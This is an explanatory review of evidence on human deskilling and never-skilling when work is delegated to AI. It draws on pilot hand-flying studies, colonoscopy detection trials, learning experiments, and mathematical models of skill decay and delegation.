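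The difference between the two groups could still come from the aircraft rather than from practice, because every short-haul pilot flew an Airbus A320 and every long-haul pilot flew the much larger A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar acknowledge this in *Stirring the Pot* (2018), a further analysis of the same 126 pilots, but point out that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. This makes practice the more likely explanation but does not rule out the aircraft. The 57 pilots in the earlier paper appear to overlap with the 126, so the papers are best read as one body of evidence.

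The 2018 analysis also shows how to get more out of a score. A pilot's total error *E*, measured as the root mean square distance from the ideal path, combines a constant offset *m* with a fluctuation *s* around it:

*E*² = *m*² + *s*²

A pilot who averages 0.4 dots to one side and fluctuates by 0.3 around that average has a total error of 0.5, and so does one with an offset of 0.3 and a fluctuation of 0.4. Similarly, a claims assessor whose valuations are consistently too generous can have the same total error as one who is right on average but erratic. A tester who records only the total can't tell the two assessors apart, although the first may need only a correction and the second may need a lot of practice.

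### Self-ratings and rehearsed failures

Asking people whether they could still do the work is much cheaper than testing them, but much less reliable. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 US airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres using only the instruments. When asked, 53% agreed strongly that they could fly a sequence covering most of these manoeuvres, and the other 47% agreed somewhat. A check pilot then graded them from 1 to 5, with 4 as the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre, ranging from 3.2 for take-off to less than 2.4 for holding, in which an aircraft circles in a set pattern while it waits.

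Nearly four in five of the same pilots agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined, but they still thought they had enough skill left. *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983) reports a similar gap among private pilots. Eight months after qualifying, they could judge their overall proficiency moderately well but could not say which skills they had lost. A manager might therefore use self-ratings to decide which department to test first, but not what to retrain.

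Written examinations did no better in that study. Scores fell over the first eight months but were unrelated to the errors pilots made in the air. At 24 months, every pilot failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control, which a written test would be unlikely to reveal. By then only 21 of the 42 participants remained. An institution that runs repeated drills should record who drops out, since staff who doubt their own skill have a reason to avoid them.

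Gillen's results look much worse than Casner's, partly because Gillen used a stricter standard. Casner and colleagues counted a departure from the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Gillen gave a needle at its limit for more than ten seconds a 2, two grades below the certification standard. The same flying could therefore count as largely intact in one study and substandard in the other. Grading by eye adds uncertainty because flight instructors can disagree considerably about the same performance. The tester should score the AI-off drill from recorded data where it exists, and otherwise have two people grade the drill independently.

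Gillen also found no significant difference between pilots of large and small jets, although small-jet pilots land far more often. This fits poorly with the German results, but the study had only 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

The pilots in Gillen's study flew each manoeuvre without a briefing, a practice that airlines call a "first look". This matters because people can pass a familiar exercise from memory. In Casner's study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument indications in their airline's regular training did no better on any of the three failures than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few well-known faults. Similarly, bank staff who rehearse the same simulated outage every spring will become good at handling that particular outage. A better AI-off drill would change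 the fault and the mix of cases each time, without announcing them in advance.

Routine airline checks still provide limited evidence of how well pilots fly by hand. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, notes that examiners usually assess hand-flying briefly, as part of a larger scenario, and seldom as a separate skill. Yet the automation is on for 90% of flight time, according to a US regulator's estimate reported in the audit summary *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that in an international survey of about twenty airlines, 30% admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. Every European airline claimed to know, but Sunjoo Advani, who presented the results, questioned some of those answers. The survey is small and relies on training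 managers' own reports.

Some pilots in the survey said they avoid flying by hand because the airline's data monitoring might flag a deviation, and they "don't want to show up as being the bad guys". Staff who expect a poor result in an AI-off drill to count against them will likewise find reasons to keep the AI system on. The institution needs individual results to retrain people, but it can keep those results out of pay and promotion decisions.

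### How much sixteen results can establish

In Casner's study, 7 of 16 pilots (44%) misjudged the missed approach point. If they had been randomly drawn from a large pool of pilots, the exact 95% confidence interval for the pool's failure rate would run from about 20% to 70%, so the result doesn't establish whether most pilots in that pool would make the error.

Even a perfect score leaves considerable doubt. If a proportion *q* of the pool would fail, the probability that 16 randomly chosen people all pass is (1 − *q*)¹⁶. Setting this equal to 2.5%, the same cut-off that the interval above uses at each end, gives

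*q* = 1 − 0.025^(1/16) ≈ 0.21

Even if all 16 people tested pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in five. To lower that upper limit to 5%, an institution would need to test 72 people and have all of them pass. These calculations don't account for the effect of using volunteers, which could shift the result in either direction by an unknown amount.

A small department needs a smaller sample. If a hospital has 20 radiologists and two are below standard, a random draw of 16 would miss both only about 3% of the time. Testing all 20 would be simpler, but each person's score would still be uncertain. A radiologist who finds 8 of 10 cancers in a test has a measured rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. Giving each radiologist more cases would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't substitute for testing more radiologists. Casner's 48 altitude assignments came from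 16 pilots with three each, so they are weaker evidence about pilots in general than one assignment for each of 48 pilots would be.

A workforce's average score can also meet a standard that an important part of the workforce fails. Haslbeck and colleagues tested 27 long-haul captains in 2014. The captains' largest deviations above the descent path averaged 0.8 dots, within the one-dot limit, but seven captains exceeded the limit in one direction or another. Scores varied widely among the captains and much less among the first officers, so the average represented the captains, the less practised group, less accurately.

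Suppose a hospital needs its radiologists to find at least 80% of cancers unaided. The nine on the day shift each find 90%, and the three on the night shift each find 70%. Their average is 85%, which meets the standard, but the night shift falls below it, and so does the service for every patient whose scan arrives at night. The hospital should therefore score each shift as well as each person. Here it could easily fix the problem by swapping two of the night readers with two from the day shift, which would put both shifts above 80%.

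## Finding out whether AI caused a loss of skill

Suppose a hospital tests its night radiologists without the AI system, and they find only 70% of cancers. The hospital knows it can't rely on them to take over the reading, but it doesn't know whether the system caused the low score. They may have found 70% before the hospital adopted the system, or the scans in the test may have been unusually hard. If the system is eroding their skill, their score will probably keep falling until the hospital gives them regular work without it, but if they were never good enough, the hospital has to change how it trains and hires.

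AI can lower an unaided score in several ways. *Deskilling* happens when people lose a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* happens when newcomers don't acquire a skill because the AI system does the work they would have learned on. People whose skill is intact can also do badly for a while because a familiar aid is missing. For example, a doctor used to software that marks every suspicious spot may search less carefully on a day when it is off.

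A lapse of attention might pass within days, once the doctor has adjusted to working without the AI's marks. An expert who has lost the skill needs longer because they have to relearn it. Someone who never had the skill has to train from the beginning, which takes years for a radiologist. Three departments with the same score today could therefore have very different restoration times.

### Comparisons that could show a cause

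The easiest comparison is between people's work with the AI system and without it, but it doesn't measure a loss of skill. If radiologists find 90% of cancers with the software and 80% without it, the gap shows how much the software contributes. They may also have found 80% before the hospital bought it, in which case they have lost no skill. As *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* points out, people who do worse after losing a useful tool have not necessarily been harmed by using it. To show harm, a researcher has to compare their unaided performance with what it would have been had they never used the system. Nobody can observe how they would have performed in that case, so each study design relies on a substitute.

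Testing the same people before and after the AI system arrives keeps lasting differences between people, such as talent and initial training, from affecting the comparison. But it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed between the tests, such as the patients, the workload or the equipment. It also requires a measurement from before the system arrived, which an institution can't collect afterward.

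Adding a group that never used the system deals with some of these other changes. If *E* is the average unaided score of the exposed group and *U* that of the unexposed group, with 0 for before and 1 for after, the estimated effect of exposure is

(*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

Comparing the change in a group that received AI with the change in a group that did not removes the effect of anything that moves both equally. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports such figures from American veterans' hospitals. At 42 facilities that received an AI device, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At 97 facilities without the device, it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. The estimated effect is 4.2 + 0.7 = 4.9 percentage points, whereas a before-and-after comparison alone would have given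 4.2. The doctors had the device available when researchers measured them, so the result shows how much it helped, not how well they would do without it. The same subtraction works on unaided scores, but it gives a wrong estimate if the two groups would have changed differently anyway, for instance because a hospital gave the software to its busiest departments first.

Random assignment of access to AI protects against confounding because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. It needs enough units to work. If a hospital tosses a coin to decide which of its two departments gets the software, the departments will still differ in many other ways. The result also covers only the length of the trial, so a six-month trial can't reveal a loss that takes ten years to develop.

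An outage takes the AI system away from people at work who have not volunteered or been warned. It shows how they perform in the first hours, which matters most to an institution that can tolerate only a short disruption. But outages may coincide with heavy demand or other computer faults, and surprise alone can slow people down. Most outages are also too short to show whether performance would have recovered.

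### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The most discussed evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It doesn't measure how many adenomas the doctor missed, because nobody knows how many the patients had, but patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate can fall without any change in the doctor's skill if fewer of the patients are men or older people, who have more adenomas.

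Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, doctors performed colonoscopies with or without the software, assigned at random by examination date. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. In the second period, the doctors were using AI in their other examinations.

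*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. The journal has issued a corrigendum, which is worth checking before reusing these figures.

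The decline did not extend to the most dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, explains that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small polyps. But with so few cases, the study could have missed a large change in the number of cancers detected.

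### The dispute over the Polish result

Between the two periods, the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, and the share of patients who had sedation rose from 77% to 82%. The larger share of men can't explain the drop in detection. Men in the study had 1.78 times the odds of an adenoma being found, so having more of them should have raised the detection rate by a little under one percentage point. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends among the other possible explanations. The study had no comparison group of Polish centres that did not use AI that winter, which would have helped to rule these out.

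Case selection could also have produced the decline. Zhou notes that the paper does not make clear whether every patient in the later unaided group was randomly assigned. If doctors sometimes chose AI-assisted examinations for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the patients left in the unaided group would have had fewer of them.

A heavier workload could also explain a fall in detection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had never used the software. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this explanation.

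Osmani also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Under this explanation, unlike those about patients and workload, AI may still have caused the decline. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a similar explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots growths, doctors may watch each frame less closely and focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless unless the institution fails to preserve the abilities it would need without AI, and they recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately.

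Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying to van de Sande and colleagues and to two other letters, cited an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when detection software was on. This fits a change in how doctors search. They also described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

Their reply also suggests that the trials that found AI helpful may have overestimated its benefit. In 44 randomised trials pooled in an analysis that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If using AI had already made some doctors worse at unaided examinations, part of that eight-point gap would reflect their loss of skill. Zhou answers that nobody can tell whether this happened without knowing if the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used AI before.

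Siddique adds that detection rates fell most among the doctors who started with the highest rates. The study is too small to support this. Each doctor performed about 42 unaided examinations before AI and 34 after. A doctor with a long-run detection rate of 28% would score below 20% or above 36% about a quarter of the time in 42 examinations, by luck alone. Doctors who score highest in one period have usually had some luck as well as skill, so their scores tend to drop in the next period even if their skill hasn't changed.

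### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In a Norwegian trial that appeared in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal.

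The Norwegian result does not clearly contradict the Polish one. The 95% interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so the data are compatible with a true fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, while the Polish decline did not appear in advanced adenomas and may have been concentrated in small ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when tested, whereas the experienced Norwegian doctors did their final unaided examinations on average about four months after those with AI, which would have given them time to recover. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear after AI is removed.

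The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The final rate is higher than the first mostly because three doctors with low detection rates did a smaller share of the work. They performed only 17, 25 and 14 examinations in the last phase, compared with about 100 each in the first. If each doctor's final rate is weighted by the number of examinations she did in the first phase, the group's rate after AI is about 30%, slightly below where it began. Pedersen and colleagues also found almost no change (an odds ratio of 1.03) using a statistical model that accounts for differences between doctors. An institution that compares departmental averages over time can likewise mistake a change in its staff, or in how they share the work, for a change in skill.

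*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) reports that unaided detection did not decline over three years at a Japanese centre that installed detection software in half its examination rooms. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. But the same doctors worked in both kinds of room, so there was no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. Without one, improvement from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI.

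In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors in this study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients when working without AI and in only 0.7% when working with it. They suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group answers that the cancers were few (31 and 16) and averaged two centimetres across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. The group attributes the difference to something about the patients that the matching missed. Such a mismatch would also weaken the main result, because patients with more to find would have raised the detection rate without AI.

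### Students and programmers who learned with AI

Evidence about never-skilling has to come from learners. It is useful to compare people who learned with AI to similar people who learned without it. A before-and-after comparison is of little use because someone who has not yet learned a skill has no skill to lose.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned high-school mathematics classes to practise with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version designed to give hints and withhold answers, or with no AI. The students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did better in practice but scored 17% lower in the exam. Those who had used the tutor did much better in practice and about as well in the exam.

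*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* reanalyses these data and finds the loss less certain. The researchers assigned whole classrooms, 44 in all, so the 2,848 student sessions contain much less independent information than their number suggests. Assignment to the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores by an estimated 0.054, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. With a correction for the small number of classrooms, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.124 to a gain of 0.015. The tutor's advantage over the ordinary chatbot in the exam is also uncertain, at 0.050 with an interval from −0.020 to 0.120. The practice gains hold up under the same correction. The experiment therefore gives clear evidence that good work with AI did not lead to better work without it, but weaker evidence that unrestricted use did harm. The exam took place minutes after the practice, so it did not measure what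 the students would have remembered a month later.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. They randomly assigned the programmers to complete coding tasks with or without access to an AI assistant, using a Python library none of them had used before. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

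Some of the programmers with the assistant did well in the quiz, mainly those who had asked it for explanations. Those who had let it write or repair the code did worst. The experiment assigned the assistant at random, but the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. To find out whether asking for explanations protects skill, a researcher would have to assign that way of working at random too. The experiment also covered only one short session, so it shows how never-skilling might begin, but not how far behind a programmer would be after two years of work with an assistant.

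Learners can also pick up an AI system's mistakes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* reports an experiment in which 86 medical students practised diagnosis with or without an AI system that was usually right but consistently wrong on one type of case. When both groups later worked without AI, the students who had used it got 26% of those cases wrong, compared with 1% in the other group. They did slightly better than the other group on the remaining cases, so it would be misleading to call them unskilled. But a hospital that stopped using the AI system for diagnosis because of that fault would find that its doctors now made the same error.

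Early training with AI doesn't always leave people worse off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, using existing records, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

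### Customer-support agents during AI outages

The strongest evidence that people can keep what they gain from AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by chat. The company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies, so agents still waiting for it served as a comparison group. The assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by about 15% on average, and less experienced agents gained the most.

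The assistant sometimes failed for technical reasons. During these outages, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. The gain was larger after longer use and among agents who had followed its suggestions more closely. This suggests that agents had learned better replies from the assistant, because the gain should have vanished during outages if it had merely been doing part of their work. However, handling time is a limited measure because it doesn't capture the quality of the replies.

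The customer-support agents saw every suggestion, decided whether to use it and found out how the customer reacted. Radiologists can't learn this way from scans that software closes on its own. The customer-support result is therefore good evidence about AI that advises people, but weak evidence about functions an institution has fully delegated.

### Telling deskilling, never-skilling and loss of attention apart

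A single unaided test can't separate these explanations, because all three produce a low score. Records of earlier unaided performance identify the people who once had the skill. The institution can track how those people's scores change over repeated sessions without AI. The patterns below are what one would expect from the definitions, but researchers have not yet confirmed them for AI.

| Explanation | Earlier unaided score | Effect of a reminder to search systematically | Course over repeated unaided work |
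|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of attention | Good | Large and immediate | Recovers within a few sessions |
| Deskilling | Good | Small | Recovers gradually with practice |
| Never-skilling | Poor or absent | Small | Improves at roughly a beginner's pace |

The Polish study doesn't show which of the first two rows applies, because it pooled three months of unaided examinations that doctors performed between examinations with AI. In a follow-up, researchers could remind doctors on randomly chosen unaided days that they are working without AI and should inspect each part of the bowel in turn. If detection recovered on those days, that would show the doctors still had the skill.

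A randomised crossover trial would reveal more. Budzyń and colleagues called for trials of this kind, according to Allan Tucker of Brunel University in comments also published by the Science Media Centre. Suppose doctors are randomly assigned to two equal groups. One group uses AI for six months while the other works without it, and then they swap. An unaided test at six months compares doctors who have used AI with doctors who have not. Over the next six months, the doctors who started with AI work without it, and their monthly scores show how quickly any loss disappears. A lingering effect of the first treatment is a nuisance in a drug trial, but here the institution needs to measure it because it bears directly on restoration time.

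Such a trial is too large for most hospitals to run alone. Researchers need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual 5% significance level. They need more if results vary from doctor to doctor. Several hospitals could pool their results, or one hospital could test its doctors on recorded examinations with known growths, as in an AI-off drill.

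For newcomers, the trial has to begin during training. A hospital could randomly assign some trainees to spend their first year reading without AI and give everyone the same unaided test at the end. The hospital has to start the trial while it is still introducing the system, because once every trainee learns with AI, there is nobody to compare them with.

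## Forecasting skill from the practice that remains

An AI-off drill shows how well people can do the work today. A hospital that might have to take back mammogram reading in three years also needs to know how well its radiologists will read by then. That depends on how fast skill fades without use, how fast practice rebuilds it, and how much practice the AI system leaves them. Researchers have measured fading and relearning for many older tasks, but for work shared with AI they mostly have models, and they have assumed most of the rates in those models.

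### How fast skill fades and returns

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is a meta-analysis of 53 articles on people who had stopped practising a trained skill. The average loss ranged from almost nothing within a day of training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. People lost less skill on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, which fits the later results from pilots.

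If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations puts the average person below about 92% of those who have just finished training. For radiologists, the resulting drop in cancer detection rate depends on how much the rates of newly trained readers vary. If their standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the drop is 7 points, and if it is 10, the drop is 14. A hospital would therefore need its own readers' scores to use the 1.4 figure.

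People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a forecast needs their past scores as well as their current ones. In the 1960 flight-trainer experiment, for example, students regained control of the aircraft in fewer sessions than their original training had taken.

These studies cover people who stopped practising altogether. When a function is delegated to AI, people usually still do some of the work, so a forecast also has to account for that practice.

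### The engagement share that holds skill constant

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, propose a simple model of partial practice. A worker shares a task with an AI system that does it better than she does when it works, but that fails in a proportion *p* of cases. Her *engagement share*, *h*, is the proportion of the work in which she takes an active part although the system could do all of it. She learns from the work she takes part in, at a rate *f*, and loses skill on the work she leaves to the system, at a rate *g*. If her skill is *s* and the system's is *K*, then over one period her skill changes by

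(1 − *p*)(*K* − *s*)[*fph* − *g*(1 − *h*)]

The term *fph* is what she learns, and it contains *p* because the model requires failures for learning. The term *g*(1 − *h*) is what she forgets. Her skill stays level when the two are equal, which gives

*h* = *g* / (*fp* + *g*)

*The Institutional Window* applies this formula to five occupations. For radiology it sets *p* = 0.10, *f* = 0.40 and *g* = 0.45, so *h* = 0.45 / (0.04 + 0.45) ≈ 0.92. The claim that radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten themselves comes from this calculation. The share is about 75% for software development and auditing, 76% for legal research and 81% for social work. A more reliable system raises the required share because people see fewer failures to learn from. If the radiology system failed in 1% of cases, radiologists would have to read 99% of all cases themselves.

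The result depends heavily on the ratio of forgetting to learning, *g*/*f*, which is 1.125 for radiology. If radiologists learned ten times as fast as they forgot, the required share would fall to 50%, and at a hundred times as fast, to 9%. Andreas Bauer, who wrote the paper, varies *g* by half in each direction and gets shares between 85% and 94%, but that range omits most of the uncertainty. Bauer cites no source for radiology's learning rate or failure rate, and rates forgetting as high based on the disputed Polish colonoscopy study. The forgetting rate for software developers is based on a fall in employment among young workers, which measures hiring rather than forgetting. Bauer also declares a commercial interest in the subject, as head of a compliance and strategy consultancy and as author and publisher of a practitioners' book that draws on this research.

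Pilots provide a rough check. They fly by hand for only about a tenth of flight time, yet the Boeing 747 pilots had kept their hand-flying skills well. Some skills evidently last even when people do far less than nine-tenths of the work themselves, so a single figure for a whole occupation is likely to be wrong for many of the skills within it.

Even with the right rates, the formula gives only the share that maintains current skill. A department whose readers find 70% of cancers and need to find 80% must give them more practice than that. The formula also covers only people less skilled than the AI system. Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at or above its level keeps their skill without practice, which is hard to believe of the expert readers a hospital would rely on most.

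The underlying equation also describes the course of a decline poorly. Suppose a radiologist's skill is 0.80, the system's is 0.90, and she stops reading images altogether. With Bauer's rates, she loses 0.04 in the first period, 0.08 in the third and 0.22 in the sixth, and has no skill left after the seventh. These losses speed up, whereas forgetting is usually fast at first and then slows. Bauer also does not say how long a period is. The required share does not depend on this, because the unit of time cancels out, but it is needed to predict when the loss will occur.

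### Learning from the AI system's correct outputs

The 92% figure assumes that radiologists learn nothing from a case that the AI system gets right. If checking a correct output teaches a fraction *k* as much as dealing with a failure, the formula becomes

*h* = *g* / (*f*[*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)] + *g*)

With *k* = 0.2, the bracket rises from 0.10 to 0.28 and the required share falls to 80%. The share is 67% with *k* = 0.5 and 53% with *k* = 1. A more reliable system still raises the required share, except when *k* = 1, where reliability has no effect.

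Bauer expects *k* to be close to zero and cites an experiment on reading mammograms with AI suggestions. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This shows that a wrong suggestion can mislead a reader on the case in front of her, but it doesn't measure what she learns from checking right ones. The customer-support agents who still worked faster during outages had apparently learned from their assistant's suggestions, which is evidence against a value near zero. *k* probably also depends on how people check. A radiologist who records her own opinion before she sees the software's can compare the two on every case, while one who glances at the output and approves it has very little to learn from. Bauer calls *k* the most valuable parameter to estimate directly.

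People also have to find out that the system failed. A cancer that the software missed may be found only at the woman's next screening, and the radiologist who read the earlier scan may never hear of it. If radiologists hear of only one failure in five, the failure rate they can learn from is 2%, and with *k* = 0 the required share rises to 98%.

A department can lower this figure by choosing which cases its staff practise on. If half the cases that radiologists read themselves were archived ones that the software had got wrong, they would need to read about 69% to keep the same balance of learning and forgetting. Careful choice of cases may therefore preserve more skill than a larger number of them, provided that people do learn more from the software's failures.

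### The share an employer would choose

An employer interested in profit may not choose the share that holds skill constant. In Singh and colleagues' model, every hour that a worker spends on a task the AI system does better reduces output now, and the employer benefits only later, when the system fails and the worker has to take over. A more reliable future system fails less often, so if workers cannot leave, the employer engages them less, or at most the same amount.

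A modest improvement in expected reliability can remove the commercial case for practice, as the illustrative values behind one of their figures show. The system fails in 45% of cases now, and the employer expects it to fail in 35% later. For a worker with a skill of 0.25, half that of the current system, under the equations the most profitable choice is to involve her in about 61% of the work, slightly more than the 57% needed to maintain her skill. If the employer expected a failure rate of 30% instead, the most profitable share would be zero.

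If workers can instead move between two firms that pay the same, a firm can attract them by offering work that builds their skills, because skill raises their later pay. Greater reliability then has two opposing effects. It gives workers fewer failures to learn from, which makes active work less attractive to them, but it also raises the output a firm gets from each worker it attracts. In one example, engagement peaks when the AI system fails about half the time. Institutions mostly delegate to systems that fail much less often than that. In this example, making such systems more reliable would lower the most profitable share of active work while raising the share needed to hold skill constant.

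Worker mobility can also change who gets the practice. An employer whose workers cannot leave gives the most work to the least skilled, because each hour of practice adds more to their skill and they cost less to employ. The employer lets the skills of better workers decline towards the level it needs. When workers can move, firms may favour the more skilled instead. A hospital that relies on a few strong readers as its fallback should therefore check who gets the unaided cases, since a department average could hide the fact that those readers get none.

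In another of their examples, one of two identical firms ends up training workers, while the other hires from the same pool without training anyone and earns more. An institution that plans to recruit skilled people when it needs them may be relying on training that its competitors also have a reason to avoid.

### Models in which skill collapses

In many workplaces, staff decide for themselves how much to leave to an AI system. As their own skill falls, the system looks better by comparison, and they delegate more. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this feedback with two equations. Let *S* be people's skill and *D* the share of work they delegate, both between 0 and 1, and let *K* be the AI system's capability:

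d*S*/d*t* = *f*(*S* + *ε*)(1 − *S*)(1 − *D*) − *gSD*

d*D*/d*t* = *a*(*K* − *S*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *bD*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, people learn only from the work they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small constant *ε*, normally 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. In the second equation, delegation grows when the system is better than the people (at a rate *a*) and when colleagues delegate too (at a rate *b*).

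Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while the system's capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. They call this collapse the enrichment paradox, after an ecological model in which a richer food supply destabilises a population. The simulated threshold is near 0.85, but it ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the assumptions. Park and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis because no one has yet observed such a threshold.

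Recovery from near-zero skill is extremely slow in this model, even after the AI system is removed. Skill starts to grow at a rate of *fε*, or 0.0005 per unit of time with the simulation's learning rate of 0.05. The paper's supplement estimates that reaching half of full skill takes about 2,000 units, but that ignores the way learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation gives about 92 units, close to the 78 that the main text reports for recovery. Someone who still has a quarter of full skill would reach half in about 21 units. The simulation does not tie its unit to weeks or years, so the model is better suited to comparing these cases than to predicting how long recovery would take.

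The equation also does not include past skill, so a lapsed expert and a beginner with the same score improve at the same speed, contrary to the evidence on relearning. Park and colleagues partly allow for this by raising *ε* to 0.25 for individuals who retain traces of an old skill, which shortens recovery to 28 units. The slower recovery fits an institution that has lost the experienced staff who could teach their successors.

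The simulations also tested compulsory practice. With a capability of 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people would still have less than a third of full skill. Even a 40% requirement left average skill at 0.53. Whether either level is enough depends on the minimum service, so an institution should judge the requirement by the skill that remains, not by the percentage improvement.

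Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study a similar feedback mathematically. In their model, people delegate more whenever the AI system's results are better than their own:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*(1 − *S*)[(1 − *D*)(1 − *S*) − *cDS*]

d*D*/d*t* = *vD*(1 − *D*)[(1 − *S*)² − (1 − *K*)²]

Here *c* is the strength of forgetting relative to learning, and *v* is how quickly people change their habits. The squared terms measure how far people and the system fall short of perfect performance.

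If an institution fixes the delegated share *D*, skill settles at (1 − *D*) / (1 − *D* + *cD*), whatever its starting level. With *c* = 2, the value in the paper's examples, delegating 20% of the work leaves skill at 0.67 and delegating 50% leaves it at 0.33. The level at which skill settles declines smoothly as *D* rises, with no sudden collapse.

If people adjust how much they delegate themselves, they end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or delegating everything and losing the skill. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. If a person's skill and the system's capability are both 0.5, the boundary is a delegated share of one third, and anyone who starts above it moves towards losing the skill. If both are 0.8, the boundary is one ninth. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more capable system always enlarges the set of starting points that lead to skill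 loss. It can also prolong the period in which delegation appears beneficial, so good results in the first year are weak evidence that a department will keep its skill.

The extremes come partly from the model's simplifications. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI system's outputs, the low-skill equilibrium rises above zero but doesn't disappear. They present the model as a guide to the possible kinds of outcome and did not calibrate it to any workforce. Its most useful implication is that a department avoids the feedback if it reserves a set share of cases for unaided work, but if it lets each reader choose that share, two equally good radiologists may end up with different levels of skill.

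### Which rates come from data

| Model | Taken from data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| *The Institutional Window* | AI failure rates in software and legal research, from published error rates | Radiology's learning and failure rates; its forgetting rate, beyond a ranking as high |
| Singh and colleagues | None | All rates in the numerical examples |
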